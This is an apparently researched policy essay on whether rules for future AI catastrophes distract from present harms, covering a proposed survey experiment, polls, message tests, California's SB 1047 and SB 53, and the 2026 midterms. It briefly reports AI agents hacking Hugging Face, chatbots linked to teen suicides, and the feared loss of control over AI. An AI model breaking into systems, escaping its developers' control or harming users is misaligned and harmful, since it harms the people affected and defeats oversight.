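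Researchers could settle much of this with a survey experiment on invented products. Suppose a government bans a new battery-powered heating belt. Half the respondents read that engineers fear the battery could burn someone, though it never has. The other half read that the belts have burned 40 people. Everyone also reads that electric blankets burn 300 people a year. Half of each group then learns that the government has banned the blankets too, and the other half learns that it has left them on sale.

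| | Blankets also banned | Blankets left on sale |
|---|---|---|
| **Belt has burned nobody** | Early rule, consistent | Early rule, inconsistent |
| **Belt has burned 40 people** | Later rule, consistent | Later rule, inconsistent |

Respondents would say whether the government had the right to ban the belt and whether people who disagree with the ban should still obey it. Separate questions would cover support, worry and what they think the government's real motive was. Without these questions, researchers could not tell a loss of legitimacy from dislike of the rule.

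To find the interaction, which is the important figure, researchers would measure how much legitimacy the ban loses when the blankets stay on sale, first for the harmless belt and then for the harmful one, and subtract the second loss from the first. If the ban loses 0.2 standard deviations for the harmless belt and 0.1 for the harmful one, the interaction is 0.1. A positive interaction would mean that leaving a dangerous neighbour unregulated reduces the legitimacy of early rules more than that of later ones.

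An interaction of 0.1 standard deviations is small but plausible, since reading about precautions raised worry about mobile phones by only about 0.16. To detect one, the experiment would have to be very large:

1. Measure answers in standard deviations and put *n* people in each group. The average answer in one group then has a standard error, or typical random error, of 1/√*n*.
2. The interaction combines four group averages. Their squared errors add up to 4/*n*, so its standard error is √(4/*n*) = 2/√*n*.
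3. By convention, researchers accept a 5 percent risk of finding an effect that does not exist and want an 80 percent chance of finding one that does. This requires the true effect to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors.
4. So 0.1 = 2.8 × 2/√*n*. This gives √*n* = 56 and *n* = 3,136.

Four groups of 3,136 make 12,544 people, a large sample but smaller than the 14,239 in the seven-country experiment on AI rules. An ordinary survey experiment with 1,000 people would have 250 in each group and could reliably detect only an interaction of about 0.35 or larger, more than twice the effect of precautions on worry about phones. We could conclude very little about the complaint if such a study found no interaction.

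Researchers could save money by first asking respondents about their general views on regulation. If those answers correlate at 0.5 with the later ones, adjusting for them removes a quarter of the variation, and 2,352 people in each group would be enough.

The design also needs a fifth group that reads only about the harmless belt. The other four groups all learn about blankets, whereas in real life people may never think of the neighbouring product. If the fifth group judged the ban as favourably as the group that knew blankets were banned too, the complaint that blankets were left alone would matter mainly when a company or campaigner raised it. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with AI and social media in place of belts and blankets.

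## Do people object to rules for future AI risks while present harms go unaddressed?

Some AI rules aim at catastrophes that have not happened, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developers' control. Critics say that these rules distract governments from the harm AI already does, and from social media, which legislators have barely regulated. Supporters of early rules also cite social media, as an example of what happens when governments wait.

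Nobody seems to have tested this complaint directly either, but researchers have asked people how much they worry about each kind of harm, which rules they want, and which warnings would make them act.

### The charge of distraction

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how the public debates risk, quotes that editorial and a *Washington Post* piece that called the danger "purely hypothetical". The same year the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* for focusing on the harm AI already causes.

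The British House of Lords took a milder view, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The Lords called fears for human survival exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation, but accepted that catastrophes cannot be ruled out. The article is more critical, arguing on behalf of poorer countries that rich countries preoccupied with extinction can overlook people who are suffering now.

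Some critics add that talk of extinction suits technology companies because it makes their products sound powerful and attracts investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each premise of this argument. The success of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, rather than the fear causing the investment. More investment also does not necessarily push present harms aside, since companies worry about harms that damage their brands. But the article concedes that technology executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves could well distract from present harms.

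### The lesson of social media

Alex Bores, the New York politician whose poll placed AI last among voters' concerns, has made the opposite argument. The Greek Courier's *The Coming War Over AI Will Define The 2026 Midterms* (2025) quotes him saying that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, had "a 10-year time in the sun" before everyone realised that social media did harm. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters backed AI safeguards in November's elections and that her party cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them.

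Facebook opened to the general public in 2006. Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16, the first national ban of its kind, took effect in December 2025. By then billions of people used social media, and legislators had to take away something already in wide use, as Collingridge would have predicted.

It is less clear what rule a government should have written in 2006. Parents then worried mostly about strangers contacting their children, and few people foresaw algorithmic feeds designed to keep users scrolling, so an early rule might have addressed the wrong danger. Researchers also still disagree about how much social media has harmed teenagers' mental health, so the harm is less settled than people who make this argument assume.

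The lesson that governments acted too late on social media also does not favour rules against catastrophe in particular. The closest successor to social media is probably the chatbots that lonely teenagers talk to every night, and the harm these do is among the present harms critics want governments to address first. Someone who has drawn that lesson could reasonably want rules for children's chatbots this year and have no opinion about extinction from AI.

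Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, traced voters' frustration with AI partly to their long-standing distrust of technology companies, especially social media platforms (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). That distrust could make any rule for AI more popular, whichever harm it targets.

### Five headlines about catastrophe

The charge of distraction includes the testable claim that warnings of catastrophe make people care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online survey experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States.

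They randomly divided the participants into four groups. One read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across topics.

Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be. The table shows how the headlines about catastrophe changed these ratings compared with the control group. Asterisks mark results that stayed statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

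| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | Not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The warnings made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, and perhaps slightly more capable of causing immediate harm too. Only one result suggests that the warnings distracted people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe expected immediate harms to matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction. The third and largest study did not reproduce the fall, and its margin of error rules out one of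 more than about 0.2 points. The simple average of the two studies is a fall of about 0.15 points, so a small distraction effect remains possible.

Participants in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophes, and that immediate harms were more likely, whatever they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, although the extinction of humanity would be far worse than a biased hiring program. Many people may not have taken the question about extinction literally.

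Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does not automatically reduce attention to present ones. An opinion article, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, goes further and argues that such worries normally reinforce each other. The first study gives that idea some support, but the evidence was weaker in the third.

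The experiments cannot settle the whole dispute, because respondents don't have to choose among harms. They can rate every harm nine out of ten, whereas a legislature can hold only so many hearings and a regulator can hire only so many inspectors. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly interprets the result as evidence against distraction in individual minds, but not against the diversion of funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

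### Wide support, but less conviction

People can worry equally about two harms and still want the government to deal with one first. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026) presents a July 2026 poll of 1,000 registered American voters by Third Way, a centre-left think tank, and the polling firm GBAO. The poll separates strong support for a proposal from total support, which also includes mild support.

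| Proposal | Strong support (%) | Total support (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect victims of scams, deepfakes and other harmful AI-generated content | 74 | 89 | 15 |
| Safety standards for chatbots used by children | 70 | 83 | 13 |
| Safety standards for the most powerful AI models | 58 | 84 | 26 |

About as many people support standards for powerful models as support standards for children's chatbots, but they feel less strongly about it. Nearly a third of those who favour standards for powerful models do so only mildly, compared with about one in six for each of the other two proposals. Mild supporters could change their minds during a campaign against the rule, but strong supporters alone make up a majority.

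The figures make it unlikely that a large group objects to rules for powerful models because scams and deepfakes should come first. If 89 percent favour helping victims and 84 percent favour standards for powerful models, at least 73 percent must favour both. But the poll did not make respondents choose between the two, and some may have read "the most powerful AI models" and thought of better deepfakes rather than catastrophe.

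Voters' fears follow the same order. They ranked children falling victim to online predators first, then the cost of living, then scams against elderly people. They ranked the pace of AI development in the bottom half and competition with China last.

Whittaker's memo puts support for ending state laws that slow innovation at 15 percent in one place and 37 percent in another. Whittaker does not label these figures, but 15 percent is probably strong support and 37 percent total support, because the memo gives both figures for other proposals. Either way, most voters did not support the idea.

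Results from other polls on state laws vary with the wording of the question. In Toscano and Bailey's *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025), only 18 to 20 percent of each income bracket supported blocking state AI laws. Yet in *Large Bipartisan Majority of Americans Want a Single National AI Development Policy*, a poll for the industry group TechNet, 68 percent agreed that state and local authorities should not set security standards for AI. Many people probably have no firm view on which level of government should act. In Third Way's poll, 30 percent thought the federal government was best suited to regulate technology, and 21 percent chose state and local governments.

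A poll by the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, comes closer to comparing the two kinds of harm. It surveyed the California district of Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who was working on a federal AI bill with Trahan. Fifty-six percent opposed weakening California's laws on catastrophic AI risk, and 58 percent opposed weakening its laws on chatbots. The difference was larger on voting. Forty-three percent said they would be less likely to support a candidate who weakened the catastrophic-risk laws, compared with 53 percent for the chatbot laws. "Weaken" is a loaded word, but the poll used it for both. As in the Third Way poll, people favoured both protections about equally but cared more about the one against a harm they could picture.

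### Why extinction is a poor slogan

The Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, tested which warnings would make people act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages, so each message came up about three times per person. In each set, respondents had to pick the most and least compelling message rather than rate each one.

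Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. People most often called inequality, mental health and existential risk least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest overall. It came last or second to last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth of six. The result for mental health depended heavily on one badly received message, so the order of the weaker themes is less certain than the gap between them and jobs or children.

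Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. They acknowledge that they borrowed these ideas from other fields and have not tested them on AI. An obvious counterexample is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that did affect public opinion. They reply that viewers already knew about Hiroshima, and that many millions of people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. On this account, a speculative harm can move people if it resembles one they remember, and AI catastrophe does not yet resemble any such harm.

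The test measured how compelling people found each message relative to the others, so a message could come last and still persuade. The researchers also did not ask whether people supported rules against the danger, so the low score is not a sign that people resent such rules.

Seismic advises campaigners to talk about jobs and children as a way to reduce catastrophic risks. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that outrage over a chatbot linked to a suicide could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help against larger dangers. They admit that legislators may instead stop at age limits for chatbots. They do not discuss the risk to legitimacy if people accept a law because it protects children and regulators later use it mainly to restrict powerful models, which may leave those people feeling misled.

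### Which harms have arrived

The dispute began as one between real and imagined harms, but some of the imagined ones have since happened.

| Harm | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Deepfakes and AI-assisted scams | Demonstrated |
| Wrong or biased automated decisions | Demonstrated, as in the false accusations of benefit fraud |
| Chatbots and self-harm among young people | Deaths have occurred, and how far the chatbots caused them is disputed |
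| Lost jobs | Early signs in entry-level work, with mass unemployment still in prospect |
| AI agents breaking into computer systems | Demonstrated in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face |
| Mass-casualty weapons made with AI's help | In prospect |
| Permanent loss of human control over AI | In prospect |

The Hugging Face attack matters most for the charge that rules for future AI risks distract from present harms. In 2023, an AI system attacking a company's computers was still a speculative danger, and it has since happened. One intrusion is far from a catastrophe, but the attack makes it harder to dismiss rules for powerful models as protection against science fiction.

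*Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that AI had been improving about twice as fast at Anthropic, a leading AI developer, as a year earlier, largely because AI was speeding up the company's own research. This change is an early sign of danger, not a harm in itself. People who fear losing control of AI have long expected it, but it probably means very little to most voters.

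A harm can be present and still unproven, as with deaths linked to chatbots. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, participants repeatedly mentioned Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots. Their families blamed the companies. A suicide has many causes, and lawsuits don't establish that chatbots were among them, but the public has reacted without waiting for studies. Google searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until news of such suicides spread in August 2025.

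### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature tried to regulate catastrophic AI risk first, passing SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and they could have been sued if it contributed to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

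Some of the reasons Newsom gave in his veto message of 29 September 2024 came close to saying that the bill distracted from present harms, though he did not say so directly. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost without considering whether anyone used them in risky settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He argued that smaller models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give people "a false sense of security". He agreed with the bill's author that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. Large technology companies had lobbied against the bill, and his message does not show how much that influenced him.

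In the month before he vetoed SB 1047, a California bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes, Governor Newsom signed 17 other AI bills, including several against deepfakes. So the campaign for SB 1047 did not stop legislators from acting on present harms.

A year later, Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, after a group of experts he had appointed published its recommendations. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and it bars them from punishing whistleblowers. It leaves out SB 1047's shutdown requirement and special liability for catastrophes. Like Europe's nanotechnology rules, it mostly requires companies to disclose information, and it met far less industry resistance than SB 1047 had. Two weeks later, Newsom signed a law requiring companion chatbot operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal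 thoughts.

In Congress, efforts to address future AI risks and present harms have come into conflict over state laws. In June 2026, the Tech Oversight Project accused Trahan of working on a deal with Obernolte that would ban state AI laws across the country. It had led more than 40 child safety, labour, environmental and watchdog groups in urging her to reject any such deal. It also said her constituents opposed weakening laws on chatbots and on catastrophic risk. The groups objected that a single national rule for powerful models might have cancelled state protections against harms that were already happening. This is the most concrete form of the complaint that future risks distract from present harms, and it depends more on how a law is written than on where the public's attention goes.

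Three AI proposals were before Congress by early December 2026, and none would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. A draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others. None of the three has become law.

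Supporters of regulation still disagree about whether present harms should come first. At a *Newsweek* discussion that Mills reports, Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, said he understood the idea of "starting with kids" but wanted comprehensive federal oversight because AI was moving so quickly. Persily thought existing liability law could deal with some specific harms but not with a threat to human existence. If he is right, rules for present harms can grow into protection against future ones, as Seismic hopes, only if legislators design them to.

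### Did any of this change votes?

Democrats won large majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026, and analysts disagree about how much AI contributed. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, said that AI drove 1 percent of votes, the lowest of any issue on his list. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The figures probably differ because few voters put AI first, but many will call it a major factor when asked about it by name.

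Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI did not seem to decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. Democrats evidently thought the subject would help them, since they ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and governors' races, according to a Semafor report quoted by Merchant (2026) in *A generative election*.

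Voters did act on AI where they could vote on it directly. The side opposing data centre development won 40 of 41 local contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed construction and rejected 13 that would have helped it. Persily saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in these votes.

But most of these voters were concerned with their own electricity bills and water supply, not with whether an AI system might escape control. Wider unease about AI may still have played a part. In the Third Way poll, 65 percent supported pausing data centre construction until the government had written rules for AI. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called the buildings "soulless", and some apparently wondered whether data centres would expand surveillance.

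Campaign spending is also poor evidence. Gage calculates that groups favouring stricter AI rules spent $44.4 million and the industry's side $27.9 million, and that all 11 candidates opposed by two of the stricter groups lost. But a group can choose to oppose candidates who were likely to lose anyway, especially in a landslide. Hashim notes that the industry's main network, Leading the Future, lost the only competitive race it entered. Bores, who had sponsored New York's law on powerful models, lost his race for Congress. None of these results shows that voters punished or rewarded a candidate for worrying about future risks too early.

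The 2028 election may be a harder test. Irwin and colleagues expect voters to judge whether politicians did anything about AI, and they argue that new policies will have to change how people feel in their daily lives. A law that helps victims of scams could do that within two years. A safety standard for powerful models would be easy to overlook, because people rarely notice the harm it prevents.
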